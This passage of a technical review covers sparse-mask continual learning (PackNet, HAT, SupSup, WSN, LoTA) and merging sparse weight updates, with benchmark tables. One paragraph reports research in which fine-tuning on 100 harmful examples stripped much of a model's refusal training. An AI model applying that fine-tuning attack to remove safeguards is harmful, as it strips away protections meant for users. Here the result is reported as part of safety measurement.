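1. Prune the network by setting the smallest half of the weights in each layer to zero.
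2. Retrain the surviving weights on ImageNet, because pruning lowers accuracy.
3. Freeze the survivors permanently.
4. Train the zeroed weights on a new task, such as recognizing bird species. The frozen weights still take part in the computation, so the new task can use features learned from ImageNet.
5. Prune the smallest 75% of the new task's weights, retrain the rest, freeze them and move on to the next task.

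PackNet also gives each task its own output layer. To run a task, it applies a mask that zeroes every weight learned for later tasks. A weight stays on for all tasks after the one that first used it, so PackNet only has to record that first task. With four tasks, this takes two bits per weight, a sixteenth of the space of a 32-bit weight.

The table shows error rates after adding three tasks. PackNet's results are averages over every order of adding them. Learning without Forgetting is a dense method meant to keep the network's old outputs the same while it trains on the new task.

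| Task | New output layer only | Learning without Forgetting | PackNet, 50% first pruning | PackNet, 75% first pruning | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.4% | 39.2% | 29.3% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Birds | 36.8% | 30.4% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| Cars | 56.4% | 23.0% | 18.1% | 15.8% | 14.0% |
| Flowers | 20.5% | 15.2% | 10.1% | 9.8% | 8.7% |

PackNet came within about 4 points of separate networks on every task, using 595 megabytes instead of 2,173. It also learned the new tasks better than Learning without Forgetting did, so its better retention didn't come from learning less.

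### What zero forgetting requires

Once PackNet has frozen a task's weights, later training can't change the network's answers on that task at all. This guarantee depends on four conditions:

- **Earlier weights stay frozen.** This includes biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs, and the task's own output layer. Weight decay has to leave them alone too.
- **Later weights are off when an earlier task runs.** Otherwise they add something to each layer's output that wasn't there when the network learned the earlier task.
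- **Normalization statistics stay fixed.** Many image networks rescale each feature using running averages of its mean and variance. These averages shift whenever new training data pass through the network, even if every weight is frozen. Mallya and Lazebnik stopped updating them after the first task. Language models generally don't keep such averages, but they do have learned scaling factors, which would have to stay fixed.
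- **The network knows which task it is running.** PackNet has no way to work this out from the input. *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review, notes the same limitation in pruning-based isolation generally.

Each task needs a different set of active weights, so the network can't produce outputs for all tasks in one pass. Pruning whole filters (groups of weights that detect one feature) would allow a single pass. But Mallya and Lazebnik could remove only about 30% of the filters before ImageNet accuracy fell substantially, which left room for just one extra task.

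The guarantee also starts only after the first pruning, which itself makes the network forget some of what it learned in pretraining. Pruning half of the weights raised ImageNet error from 28.4% to 29.3%, and pruning three quarters raised it to 30.9%, before the network had seen any new task.

### Later tasks get fewer weights

If each task takes a separate 10% of the weights, ten tasks fill the network and an eleventh gets nothing. PackNet avoids a hard limit by giving each new task a share of whatever is still free. If that share is $f$, task $t$ keeps $f(1-f)^{t-1}$ of the network and leaves $(1-f)^t$ free. With $f$ at a quarter:

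| Task | Share of the network it keeps | Still free afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 75% |
| 2 | 18.8% | 56.3% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 23.7% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 5.6% |

The tenth task keeps about a thirteenth as many weights as the first.

The effect was already visible with three added tasks. In VGG-16, pruning half of the weights for ImageNet left 67 million free. The first added task used about 17 million and the second about 13 million, leaving roughly 37 million for the third. Error on car models rose from 16.0% when cars were added first to 18.3% when they were second and 19.9% when they were third. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore recommend adding the hardest or least related task first.

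The number of weights a task keeps can't fully explain why the cars task had a higher error when it was learned third. When it came first and pruning removed 90% of its weights instead of 75%, it kept only about 7 million weights and had an error of 17.8%. When it came third, it kept about 9 million and had a higher error. Having fewer free weights to train before pruning may matter more. PackNet also makes each new task use all the earlier tasks' weights, whether or not they help.

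Freezing also fixes backward transfer at exactly zero, so learning later tasks can't improve performance on earlier ones the way it did with replay in Hui and colleagues' experiments.

One way to handle a full network is to relax the freezing. *AdaHAT* (2026) reports that methods with strict masks degrade drastically once a long sequence of tasks has used up the network's capacity. It instead allows small updates to earlier tasks' weights, which gives up the guarantee against forgetting but improves results on long sequences. SPG, described in *SPARS* (2026), similarly limits each weight's updates according to its importance.

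### Choosing what tasks share

Hard attention to the task, or HAT, assigns units (single outputs of a layer) to tasks instead of individual weights. Serrà, Surís and colleagues (2018), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*, learn a number $e_i$ for each unit and task, and multiply the unit's output by

$$a_i = \sigma(s\,e_i)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The scale $s$ starts each pass through the data near zero, which leaves every unit half on. It then rises to 400, which pushes almost every $a_i$ to 0 or 1. The network thus learns the mask and the weights together, without a separate pruning step.

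During later tasks, training multiplies the gradient of the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ by

$$1 - \min(A_i, A_j)$$

where $A_i$ is the highest value that any earlier task gave unit $i$. If earlier tasks use both units fully, the weight is frozen. If they use only unit $i$, the weight can change safely, because unit $j$ is off whenever those tasks run. With values of 0.9 and 0.8, the gradient keeps 20% of its size, so HAT guarantees zero forgetting only when the masks are exactly binary. A penalty discourages each task from claiming new units but lets it reuse old ones for free.

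Serrà and colleagues trained networks on eight image datasets in random order. They compared the final accuracy with that of a network trained on all eight at once, on a scale where 0 means equally good and −1 means no better than chance. HAT scored −0.06, elastic weight consolidation −0.25 and ordinary training −0.66. Progressive neural networks, which reserve separate weights for each task, scored −0.11 even though they can't forget. They fell short because they learned the tasks less well, since all the methods had the same total number of weights.

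*Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) avoids running out of weights by never training them. Its method, SupSup, starts with a random network and learns only which connections to switch on for each task. A large random network contains so many subnetworks that some of them do the task well. The weights can be regenerated from a single random seed, so only the masks take up space. On ImageNet split into 100 tasks, SupSup averaged 88.7% accuracy with 101 megabytes of storage, compared with 92.6% for separate networks that took up more than 10,000 megabytes. A random network has no existing abilities to preserve, but an earlier method, Piggyback, learns masks over a pretrained network.

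SupSup can also infer the task, on the assumption that the right mask will give a confident answer, meaning one with low entropy. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If an image gets probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 under mask A (entropy 0.13) and 0.60 and 0.40 under mask B (entropy 0.67), mask A is the better guess. Trying thousands of masks this way would be slow, so SupSup runs the image once through an equal mixture of all the masks and picks the one whose share, if increased, would lower the entropy fastest.

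After learning 250 scrambled-digit tasks like those used to test elastic weight consolidation, SupSup reached 94.9% accuracy without being told which task it was seeing. It still worked with 2,500 tasks. But scrambling the pixels probably makes the tasks unusually easy to tell apart. When the tasks were rotations ten degrees apart, Wortsman and colleagues used 128 images at a time to identify the task. They also report that the method fails when a mask is overconfident on another task's inputs. In the example, SupSup would choose mask B if that mask wrongly gave one answer 99% probability. *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning* (2022) removes the need for task labels in another way, by training SupSup to detect inputs that don't belong to a mask's task.

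Winning SubNetworks, or WSN, lets a new task choose which earlier weights to use. Kang, Mina and colleagues (2022), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Winning Subnetworks*, give every weight a trainable score and build each task's subnetwork from the highest-scoring weights. These can include frozen weights from earlier tasks, but training changes only weights that no earlier task selected:

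$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} \odot (1 - M_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $M_{t-1}$ equals 1 for every weight in any earlier subnetwork. If task A uses weights 1, 2 and 3, and task B selects 2, 3 and 7, training on B changes only weight 7. Under PackNet, B would have to use weight 1 too.

The four methods differ in what tasks share and what has to be stored:

| Method | What a new task trains | What it uses from earlier tasks | Storage for masks | Task label when running |
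|---|---|---|---|---|
| PackNet | Free weights | All their weights | One task number per weight | Needed |
| HAT | Weights not tied to two earlier units | Units it selects | One value per unit and task | Needed |
| SupSup | Only a mask | Nothing, though all tasks share the random weights | One mask per task | Can be inferred |
| WSN | Unused weights | Weights it selects | One compressed mask per task | Needed |

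Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, compared three of them on image benchmarks that are small by current standards:

| Benchmark | Tasks | PackNet | SupSup | WSN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five image datasets | 5 | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.4% |
| Scrambled digits | 10 | 96.4% | 96.3% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100, grouped by category | 20 | 58.8% | 61.7% | 61.8% |
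| TinyImageNet | 40 | 55.5% | 59.6% | 72.0% |
| Rotated handwritten characters | 100 | 30.7% | 58.1% | 87.3% |

The methods were nearly tied on the shortest sequences, and WSN was far ahead on the longest. The WSN figures are for the best of six densities, but on the last two benchmarks WSN beat both other methods even at its worst density.

Sharing weights between tasks makes long sequences possible. On the rotated characters, each WSN subnetwork used 5% of the weights, so 100 subnetworks with no weights in common would have needed five whole networks. WSN's total storage was about 80% of one network's. By the paper's formula, masks took up about 69 of those 80 percentage points, so all 100 tasks together used about 11% of the weights.

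PackNet probably did poorly on the characters because tasks late in the sequence had very few free weights and had to use many irrelevant old ones. Kang and colleagues attribute the result to a failure to reuse weights, but their diagram correctly shows PackNet reusing all the old ones.

### Lottery Ticket Adaptation

Two of the conditions for zero forgetting are hard to meet with language models. A single conversation can mix several tasks, so there may be no single task label for selecting a mask. Developers also usually want all the new abilities at once, which requires keeping every task's changes active.

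In *Lottery Ticket Adaptation*, Panda, Isik and colleagues (2024) tested separate masks under these conditions. Their method, LoTA, fine-tunes the whole model once, records which 10% of the weights changed most, then resets the model and trains only those weights. The older method that Ansell and colleagues describe follows the same basic steps. Unlike PackNet, LoTA doesn't delete any pretrained weights to make room.

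Panda and colleagues first trained Mistral 7B to follow instructions and measured its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate was 19.0% with both LoTA and full fine-tuning, and 15.3% with LoRA. At 1% density, LoTA's win rate fell to 13.1%. It recovered to 17.4% when they took the 1% mask from a model they had already trained at 10% density. A random mask lowered performance by about 20%.

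For tasks learned in sequence, Panda and colleagues add a rule called LoTTO that keeps later tasks from changing the weights in earlier masks. To choose the mask for task B, LoTTO fine-tunes only the weights outside task A's mask and selects those that change most. It then returns to the model trained on task A and trains only the selected weights. Panda and colleagues calculate that a model could hold 100 abilities at 1% density each. The lower win rates at 1% suggest that masks this small would cause some loss of performance.

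In the sequential experiments, the model learned to follow instructions and then trained on something else. All masks had 10% density.

| Second task | First training | Second training | Win rate afterwards | Second-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | Full | Full | 15.2 | 58.3 |
| School mathematics | Full | LoTA | 15.9 | 54.2 |
| School mathematics | LoTA | Full | 17.7 | 58.7 |
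| School mathematics | LoTA | LoTTO | 17.8 | 59.1 |
| Commonsense reasoning | Full | Full | 0.2 | 82.3 |
| Commonsense reasoning | LoTA | LoTTO | 16.5 | 83.7 |
| Mathematics, science and database queries | Full | Full | 0.5 | 75.0 |
| Mathematics, science and database queries | LoTA | Full | 11.5 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics, science and database queries | LoTA | LoTTO | 15.9 | 73.8 |

Training with LoTA and then LoTTO caused much less forgetting of the first task than two rounds of full fine-tuning, with about the same performance on the second. On commonsense reasoning, it gave both less forgetting and better second-task performance, so learning less of the second task can't explain the reduced forgetting.

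Most of the benefit came from making the first update sparse, even when the second was dense. On school mathematics, LoTA followed by full fine-tuning did as well as LoTA followed by LoTTO, within the margin of error. Making only the second update sparse barely reduced forgetting and lowered the mathematics score by 4 points. The benefit of a sparse first update is puzzling, because the dense second run could overwrite every weight that LoTA had trained. Perhaps LoTA stores the ability in fewer but larger changes that later training disturbs less, but Panda and colleagues don't test this.

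The fully fine-tuned models probably lost less than their near-zero win rates suggest, since they may simply have learned to give very short answers. Replay, which mixed old instruction data into the second round of full fine-tuning, gave a win rate of 16.3 and a mathematics score of 55.5. It helped less here than in Hui and colleagues' experiments.

The model still forgot some of the first task with separate masks. LoTTO left every weight in the first mask exactly as LoTA had trained it, but the win rate fell by 1.2 to 3.1 points because the model also contained the second task's weight changes. Removing those changes would restore exactly the first model and its original win rate, but the model would lose what it learned from the second task.

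LoTTO also protects only abilities that were learned through a mask. PackNet prunes the network to give the original ImageNet task a mask, but LoTTO doesn't assign a mask to what a language model learned in pretraining. LoTA doesn't assign one either, which may help explain why it forgot more than Source-Shielded Updates in Yamaguchi and colleagues' tests.

Panda and colleagues also fine-tuned their instruction-following model on 100 harmful examples. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 93.1% to 19.1% with full fine-tuning in both stages, and to 63.4% with LoTA and LoTTO. The second mask came from mathematics training, so the model may have learned less from the harmful examples. Panda and colleagues note that an attacker with access to the weights could still remove the safety training entirely.

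### Newer methods that don't need task labels

Several methods from 2026 avoid task labels by keeping every task's changes active, as LoTTO does. *JumpLoRA* (2026) learns a sparse mask for each task's LoRA adapter and merges the adapters into one. *CLARE* (2026), a method for classifiers, selects entries for each task from those still free in a shared adapter, then adds up the changes. With both methods, a later task can still alter the model's answers on an earlier one.

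Other methods try to identify the task from the input. *CRAFT* (Hossen, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) freezes all of a language model's weights and trains small low-rank adjustments to its internal vectors. Similar tasks share an adjustment, and a KL penalty limits how far each new task moves it. Each task also has its own adjustment in the deepest layers, which later tasks can't overwrite. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) also separates shared from task-specific knowledge, but stores both in sparse experts and chooses among them without a task label. If a model picks the wrong task-specific components, it can seem to have forgotten a task even when the stored weights haven't changed.

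Fixed masks can also become outdated during training. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) updates the set of protected weights as fine-tuning proceeds. It reports less forgetting than with ordinary fine-tuning or methods that choose the protected weights once.

*Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the weights by type of thinking instead of by task. It uses six categories from education research, including remembering, analyzing and creating. A classifier assigns each training example to a category, and training on that example changes only that category's weights. After training on 1.4 million instructions in sequence, this method had the best average score of the methods compared, across five tests of programming, exam questions and mathematics.

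They found that the six sets of weights overlapped by less than 0.002% on average, which they take as evidence that language models already contain specialized regions. The strength of that evidence depends on the size of the sets. If the figure is a share of all the weights, two unrelated sets that each held 0.45% of the model's weights would overlap by about that much by chance. They also selected the weights using gradients from asking the model to name an example's category, which may involve different weights from those used in reasoning about the example.

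This design protects the categories from each other, but it doesn't protect old examples within a category from new ones. A new analysis problem updates the same weights as earlier analysis problems, and those weights aren't frozen between problems. Jiang and colleagues caution that low overlap between the six sets doesn't prove that they work independently.

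## Merging sparse updates trained on different tasks

Sparse updates trained on different tasks should conflict less than dense ones when merged into one model, because two updates that each change few weights will seldom change the same ones. Sparse updates trained through masks did merge better than dense ones, though the averaging rule may account for part of the advantage. Models with sparse updates from reinforcement learning merged badly in one study and much better in others.

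### Adding weight changes together

The simplest merge, called task arithmetic, adds all the weight changes to the pretrained weights:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta^0 + \lambda \sum_{t} \Delta_t$$

With $\lambda = 1$, every change keeps its full size. Setting $\lambda$ to $1/N$ for $N$ tasks is the same as averaging the fine-tuned models. That keeps the merged model near the pretrained weights, but with 20 tasks, a change that appears in only one task's update shrinks to 5% of its size.

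Adding updates trained on different tasks works well if each update does not change the model's outputs on the other tasks' inputs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls this property weight disentanglement. In CLIP, a model that matches images with text, the property held best close to the pretrained weights. This helps explain why merging works better after short training at low learning rates. Small updates may therefore merge well whether or not they are sparse.

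### How often masks overlap

Two random masks of 10% density share 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of all the weights, which is a tenth of each mask. With $N$ random masks of density $p$, the share of one task's weights that at least one other task also trains is $1-(1-p)^{N-1}$:

| Density | 2 tasks | 5 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 86% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | Nearly 100% |

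Twenty masks of 10% density together cover about 88% of the weights, so the merged update is dense even though each individual update is sparse.

Masks chosen from data can overlap more than random ones. Panda and colleagues found significant overlap between the masks that LoTA chose for different tasks. Their LoTTO rule avoids this overlap when one model learns tasks in sequence, but it can't help when separate models train in parallel without knowing which weights the others will use. Random masks chosen not to overlap would prevent the problem, but LoTA works less well with random masks.

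### Changes to different weights can still interact

Suppose a model computes $y = w_2 w_1 x$ and both weights start at 1. Task A raises $w_1$ to 1.5, and task B raises $w_2$ to 1.5. Each change alone gives $1.5x$, but together they give $2.25x$. The two masks have no weights in common, yet the merged model's output is too large for both tasks.

Averaging the changes would reduce the output to $1.25 \times 1.25 \times x \approx 1.56x$, which is close to the correct output for both tasks. But suppose the correct output for task B is $0.5x$, and training on it lowers $w_2$ to 0.5 instead. Applying both changes in full then gives $0.75x$, which is wrong for both tasks, and no choice of $\lambda$ gives the correct output for both.

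For small changes, we can estimate how much task B's change affects an input $x$ from task A with

$$\sum_i \Delta_i^B \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's output. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) uses this sum as its interference term. In the first example it equals $0.5x$, although task A never changed $w_2$. It is zero when the output on task A's inputs doesn't depend on the weights that task B changed, as with a memory slot that task A's text never reads.

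*Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) introduces a method that chooses which weights to update to limit interference between tasks. On image models, its sparse changes interfered less overall than the changes from several other fine-tuning methods.

### Twenty sparse adapters in one model

In *Exploring Sparse Adapters for Scalable Merging of Parameter Efficient Experts*, Arnob, Su and colleagues (2025) report the largest direct test of masked training. They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a chat model with 3.8 billion weights, separately on 20 language tasks and merged the results. Their sparse adapters train 10% of the weights in the attention layers' query, key and value matrices, or 2.37% of the model.

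They tested each merged model on the 20 training tasks and on 10 others. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order:

| Training | Merging rule | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse adapters | Average over the tasks that trained each weight | 51.44 | 43.09 |
| LoRA | Average over all 20 | 45.96 | 44.01 |
| Full fine-tuning | Average over all 20 | 45.33 | 38.98 |
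| Full fine-tuning | TIES | 50.21 | 46.16 |
| Full fine-tuning | Task arithmetic | 39.40 | 25.31 |
| One model trained on all tasks together | None | 77.15 | 54.00 |

Among the merged models, sparse adapters scored highest on the training tasks, but fully fine-tuned models merged with TIES scored within 1.3 points of them and did better on unseen tasks. Every merged model scored far below joint training.

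The rule for averaging sparse adapters gives them an advantage. If $k_i$ tasks trained weight $i$, the merged change is

$$\Delta_i^{\text{merged}} = \frac{1}{\max(k_i, 1)} \sum_t \Delta_{t,i}$$

Suppose one task raises a weight by 0.4, another raises it by 0.2 and the other 18 leave it frozen. This rule averages the two updates to get 0.3, whereas dividing their sum by all 20 tasks would give 0.03. If only the first task trained the weight, the rule would keep its update of 0.4.

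If 20 tasks each changed a random 10% of the weights, and each weight were averaged only over the tasks that changed it, a task's changes would keep about 44% of their size on average. LoRA and full fine-tuning change nearly all the weights they train, so averaging leaves only 5% of each task's change. TIES also averages only over the tasks whose changes survive its trimming and sign vote, and switching from plain averaging to TIES closed about four fifths of the gap between full fine-tuning and sparse adapters. A fairer test would tune the overall scale of the merged change for every method. Task arithmetic did worse than averaging, so scaling up the dense changes may not help, but Arnob and colleagues used recommended settings for task arithmetic instead of searching for the best ones.

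The choice of weights affected the merged score about as much as using a sparse adapter instead of LoRA. Every 100 steps during the first pass through the data, Arnob and colleagues multiply each weight's change so far by its current gradient and select the weights with the highest products. Selecting by gradient size instead lowered the merged score from 51.44 to 48.04, and selecting by the size of the change lowered it to 47.37. With the drop-and-grow rule of Ansell and colleagues, the score was 46.23, almost the same as for LoRA. All these adapters had the same density, and their scores before merging differed by less than two points.

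It isn't clear why their selection rule works best. They say it favors weights whose gradients keep pointing the same way, but gradient descent moves each weight against its gradient. A positive product therefore means the latest batch is pushing the weight back towards its starting value.

They also measured how much of the damage came from overlapping weights. Before merging, the adapters averaged 77.54 on their own tasks. When each task used the merged values for the weights in its own mask and the pretrained values everywhere else, performance fell by 20.61%. Adding the other tasks' changes to the remaining weights lowered it by another 13.05% of the original score. So nearly two fifths of the loss came from changes to weights the task hadn't trained, as in the two-weight example.

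Merged adapters performed best at 10% density, although single adapters did best at 50%. Arnob and colleagues think this is because denser adapters conflict more. That is plausible, but under their averaging rule more overlap also shrinks each task's changes, so the experiment can't distinguish the effect of conflict from that of shrinkage.

One pass of joint training on all the tasks' data, updating only the merged sparse weights, recovered much of the lost performance and raised the scores to 69.70 on training tasks and 50.96 on unseen ones. This requires pooling the data, and people often merge models because they can't do that.

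### Merging LoTA models

Panda and colleagues merged fewer models but on more dissimilar tasks. They trained one copy of Mistral 7B to follow instructions and others to solve school mathematics problems or summarize dialogues, then combined them with TIES. The win rate is from AlpacaEval 2, and the LoTA models had 10% density:

| Second task | Instruction training | Second-task training | Win rate | Second-task score |
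|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Full | Full | 6.9 | 59.1 |
| Mathematics | LoTA | Full | 16.1 | 60.5 |
| Mathematics | Full | LoTA | 14.0 | 59.3 |
| Mathematics | LoTA | LoTA | 15.1 | 58.4 |
| Summarization | Full | Full | 8.1 | 47.0 |
| Summarization | LoTA | Full | 13.8 | 51.8 |
| Summarization | Full | LoTA | 10.4 | 53.3 |
| Summarization | LoTA | LoTA | 15.4 | 52.7 |
| Both | Full | Full | 7.6 | 49.7 |
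| Both | LoTA | LoTA | 13.1 | 46.6 |

Before merging, the sparse and fully fine-tuned instruction models both had a win rate of 19.0. When the instruction model was merged with a model for one other task, making the instruction update sparse roughly doubled the win rate after merging. When it was merged with models for both other tasks, the all-LoTA merge still followed instructions better than the merge of fully fine-tuned models, but it lost more performance on the other tasks.

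The low win rates for fully fine-tuned models partly reflect the settings Panda and colleagues chose to report. Trimming more of one task's update favors the other task, and they picked merges that did well on the second task while keeping some ability to follow instructions. A different setting might have given a higher win rate and a lower mathematics score. The choice of settings can't explain the whole result, because the merge of a LoTA instruction model with a fully fine-tuned mathematics model was better on both measures.

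### The "Sparsity Curse"

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Sparsity Curse* that sparse weight changes merged badly. They merged published models that reinforcement learning with checkable answers had improved at mathematics. This training used no mask to limit which weights could change. Their sparsity figures leave out many small changes because they come from BF16 weights with a tolerance of 0.00001.

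The larger models all started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Reinforcement learning had left 85.7% of the weights unchanged in the model MATH-RL, 76.7% in Oat-Zero and 46.5% in GPG. For comparison, Wu and colleagues merged two models that they classed as supervised, Aryabhata 1.0 and Satori-SFT, with 3.2% and 21.8% of the weights unchanged. Each cell shows accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH, a set of harder competition problems:

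| Models | Average of the two separate scores | Averaged weights | SAR-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 89.1 / 76.3 | 82.4 / 63.0 | 86.6 / 70.8 |
| MATH-RL and GPG | 85.8 / 75.1 | 83.0 / 63.3 | 87.3 / 68.5 |
| Oat-Zero and GPG | 87.5 / 78.8 | 78.4 / 60.8 | 83.6 / 68.6 |
| Aryabhata and Satori-SFT | 86.5 / 58.5 | 94.2 / 71.9 | – |

The starting model scored 86.0 on GSM8K and 71.5 on MATH, so averaging two models trained with reinforcement learning gave a worse model than the original. Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE also failed on these pairs, though they all improved the supervised pair.

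Results were less uniform for 1.5-billion-weight models. Each standard method lowered MATH accuracy for every reinforcement-learning pair, but some methods raised GSM8K accuracy. The supervised pair's MATH accuracy also fell, by 3.7 to 14.4 points depending on the method. Two reinforcement-learning pairs have identical scores for weight averaging on both tests (55.64 and 47.34), which may be a copying error.

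Wu and colleagues found that the weight changes of two reinforcement-learning models were nearly orthogonal in almost every layer, with a cosine similarity close to zero. They argue that each run finds its own narrow shortcut to the right answers, and that averaging two shortcuts damages both. They think supervised training leads models into broad regions that the models share.

Their repair, SAR-Merging, works in three steps:

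1. Where two changes have opposite signs, keep the one from the model with higher Fisher information for that weight, estimated on a small validation set. Add the changes at all other positions.
2. Among weights that only one model changed, take the smaller half of the changes and drop some at random. Wu and colleagues drop 20% and rescale to compensate.
3. Multiply the combined change by a scaling factor and add it to the starting model.

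Suppose model A raises a weight by 0.003 and model B lowers it by 0.002. TIES would keep A's change because it is larger, but SAR-Merging keeps B's if B's output is more sensitive to that weight.

When SAR-Merging was used to combine MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, removing its sensitivity step lowered MATH accuracy from 70.8% to 63.5%, a larger drop than removing either of the other steps caused. Even with every step included, all three merged 7B pairs scored below the starting model on MATH. The method did better at combining a 1.5B mathematics model with a coding model. The merged model scored 30.9% on HumanEval, compared with 15.2% when the two models' weights were averaged and 32.9% and 36.6% for the separate models.

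### Same weights, different directions

Two updates can affect the same weights and still be orthogonal. If task A changes two weights by (0.1, 0.1) and task B changes them by (0.1, −0.1), the updates overlap completely but their cosine similarity is zero, because agreement on the first weight cancels disagreement on the second.

MATH-RL and Oat-Zero follow this pattern. Training changed 14.3% of the weights in MATH-RL and 23.3% in Oat-Zero, so about 3.3% would have changed in both if the locations were unrelated. In fact, 11.5% changed in both, or about four fifths of the weights changed in MATH-RL. About half of these shared weights moved in opposite directions, as chance would predict. Wu and colleagues describe the changes as spread far apart, but this is true only of their directions.

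Above-chance overlap in which weights change fits earlier findings on reinforcement learning, and BF16 rounding could cause some of it. How training changes a weight depends on the task, the data and random choices during training, so runs can change the same weights in different directions.

Averaging handles orthogonal changes badly because it halves each one, while changes that agree keep their full size. But this dilution alone can't explain scores below the starting model's, since half of a useful change should normally still help. Task arithmetic and RAM-Merging both scored lower than plain averaging on the pair MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, even though RAM-Merging keeps a change at full size or slightly larger when only one model made it. RAM-Merging scored 73.0 on GSM8K and 53.5 on MATH. These lower scores suggest that the changes interfered with each other, as they do in the two-weight example.

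Averaging the mathematics and coding models' changes more than halved coding accuracy, but near-orthogonality doesn't seem to be the cause. Both models changed the same 18.45% of the weights, and their changes had opposite signs on only 1.92% of all weights. About 90% of the shared weights therefore moved in the same direction, so the two sets of changes are probably far from orthogonal.

Wu and colleagues also give a geometric explanation. They projected one 1.5B pair's internal activations on GSM8K questions onto two dimensions and plotted how densely the points lay. The supervised models and their average lay on a broad connected ridge, while the reinforcement-learning models formed a narrow ridge, with their average in an unstable region beside it. But one of the reinforcement-learning models was in a similar region before merging, so being there doesn't necessarily mean that a model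 works badly.

Other studies show that a low cosine reveals little about how well two changes will merge. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) merged two 8-billion-weight models trained on digital tasks such as operating simulated apps, one on easier tasks and the other on harder ones. Their changes had cosines of only 0.06–0.10 and agreed in sign on 51.9% of shared weights. Merging still worked about as well as training one model on both sets. The merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5% of tasks, depending on the merging method, and the jointly trained model completed 16.1%, but the merged models did worse on a score that gave credit for partly completed tasks. The changes came from LoRA, so they were dense, which explains their 65% overlap in location.

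A cosine similarity near zero doesn't show that two LoRA adapters learned different things, because it can also result from random initialization. *Mostly Reading* (2026) found an average cosine of 0.0066 between LoRA adapters trained on different documents. Even adapters that received identical gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.0018 if their $A$ matrices started from independent random values.

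Results are mixed on whether making updates orthogonal helps merging. *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025) found that accuracy after merging LoRA adapters dropped significantly when the adapters were less orthogonal. But Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, forced the outputs of merged adapters to be strictly orthogonal and found that this didn't separate the concepts the adapters had learned.

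### Sparsity or the training method

The results in *Sparsity Curse* don't show that sparsity caused the failures. Among the three 7B reinforcement-learning models, Oat-Zero and GPG had the densest changes, so they should have merged best if sparsity were the problem, but averaging them caused the largest drops on both tests.

The supervised comparison is also weak. Aryabhata isn't a purely supervised model, because its developers merged existing reasoning models, then applied supervised fine-tuning and finally reinforcement learning (Rastogi, Dharashivkar and Varma, 2025). The other model in the pair, Satori-SFT, scored only 45.5 on MATH, far below the starting model's 71.5. Averaging halved whatever change had caused that drop, and the merged model's score of 71.9 was mostly a return to the starting level. The rise on GSM8K to 94.2 is harder to explain this way, because both models had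 scored about 86–87.

Some of the scores may depend on answer format. The coding model got 4.8% on GSM8K and 57.3% on the harder MATH, which suggests that its correct GSM8K answers were often marked wrong because of their format. A merged model that words its answers differently could likewise lose points without losing as much mathematical ability.

A more controlled comparison found the opposite pattern. In *Enough is as good as a feast*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on five tasks, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, then merged the models in pairs. With TIES, average performance fell by 19% for the supervised models and 7.1% for the reinforcement learning models. (The supervised drop is nearer 23% if recalculated from the five individual scores.) Reinforcement learning's advantage was smaller with plain averaging, and performance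 on logic puzzles fell by 56% with reinforcement learning and 65% with supervised training.

The size of the weight changes could explain much of this difference. On mathematics, the supervised change had a length of 6.5, compared with 0.78 for reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers gave 2.36, so the source of the answers affects the size even without reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues also moved each fine-tuned model towards the merged one and, separately, by the same distance in a random direction. Moving in a random direction did little harm to either kind of model. Moving towards the merged model clearly hurt the supervised models but not the reinforcement-learning ones, so the direction of the other task's change matters as well as its size.

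*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which introduced RAM-Merging, also found that merging helped. It combined three 7-billion-weight models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning for coding, using tools and remembering long texts. Training had changed 3.2%, 46.2% and 54.3% of their weights. On twelve tests, the starting model averaged 48.7, task arithmetic reached 58.3 and the basic version of RAM-Merging reached 64.8. Using each specialist only on its own kind of task would give 64.4.

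Yuan, Shi and colleagues then added only the changes unique to one specialist to the starting model. These changes improved performance on that specialist's tasks and hardly affected the others, but scaling them down to a third of their size removed much of the benefit. Here, dilution seems to have been a bigger problem than interference. Wu and colleagues object that two of the three models had fairly dense changes, so the result may not extend to much sparser ones. But their own densest pair merged worst, so density doesn't explain why RAM-Merging worked in one study and failed in the other.

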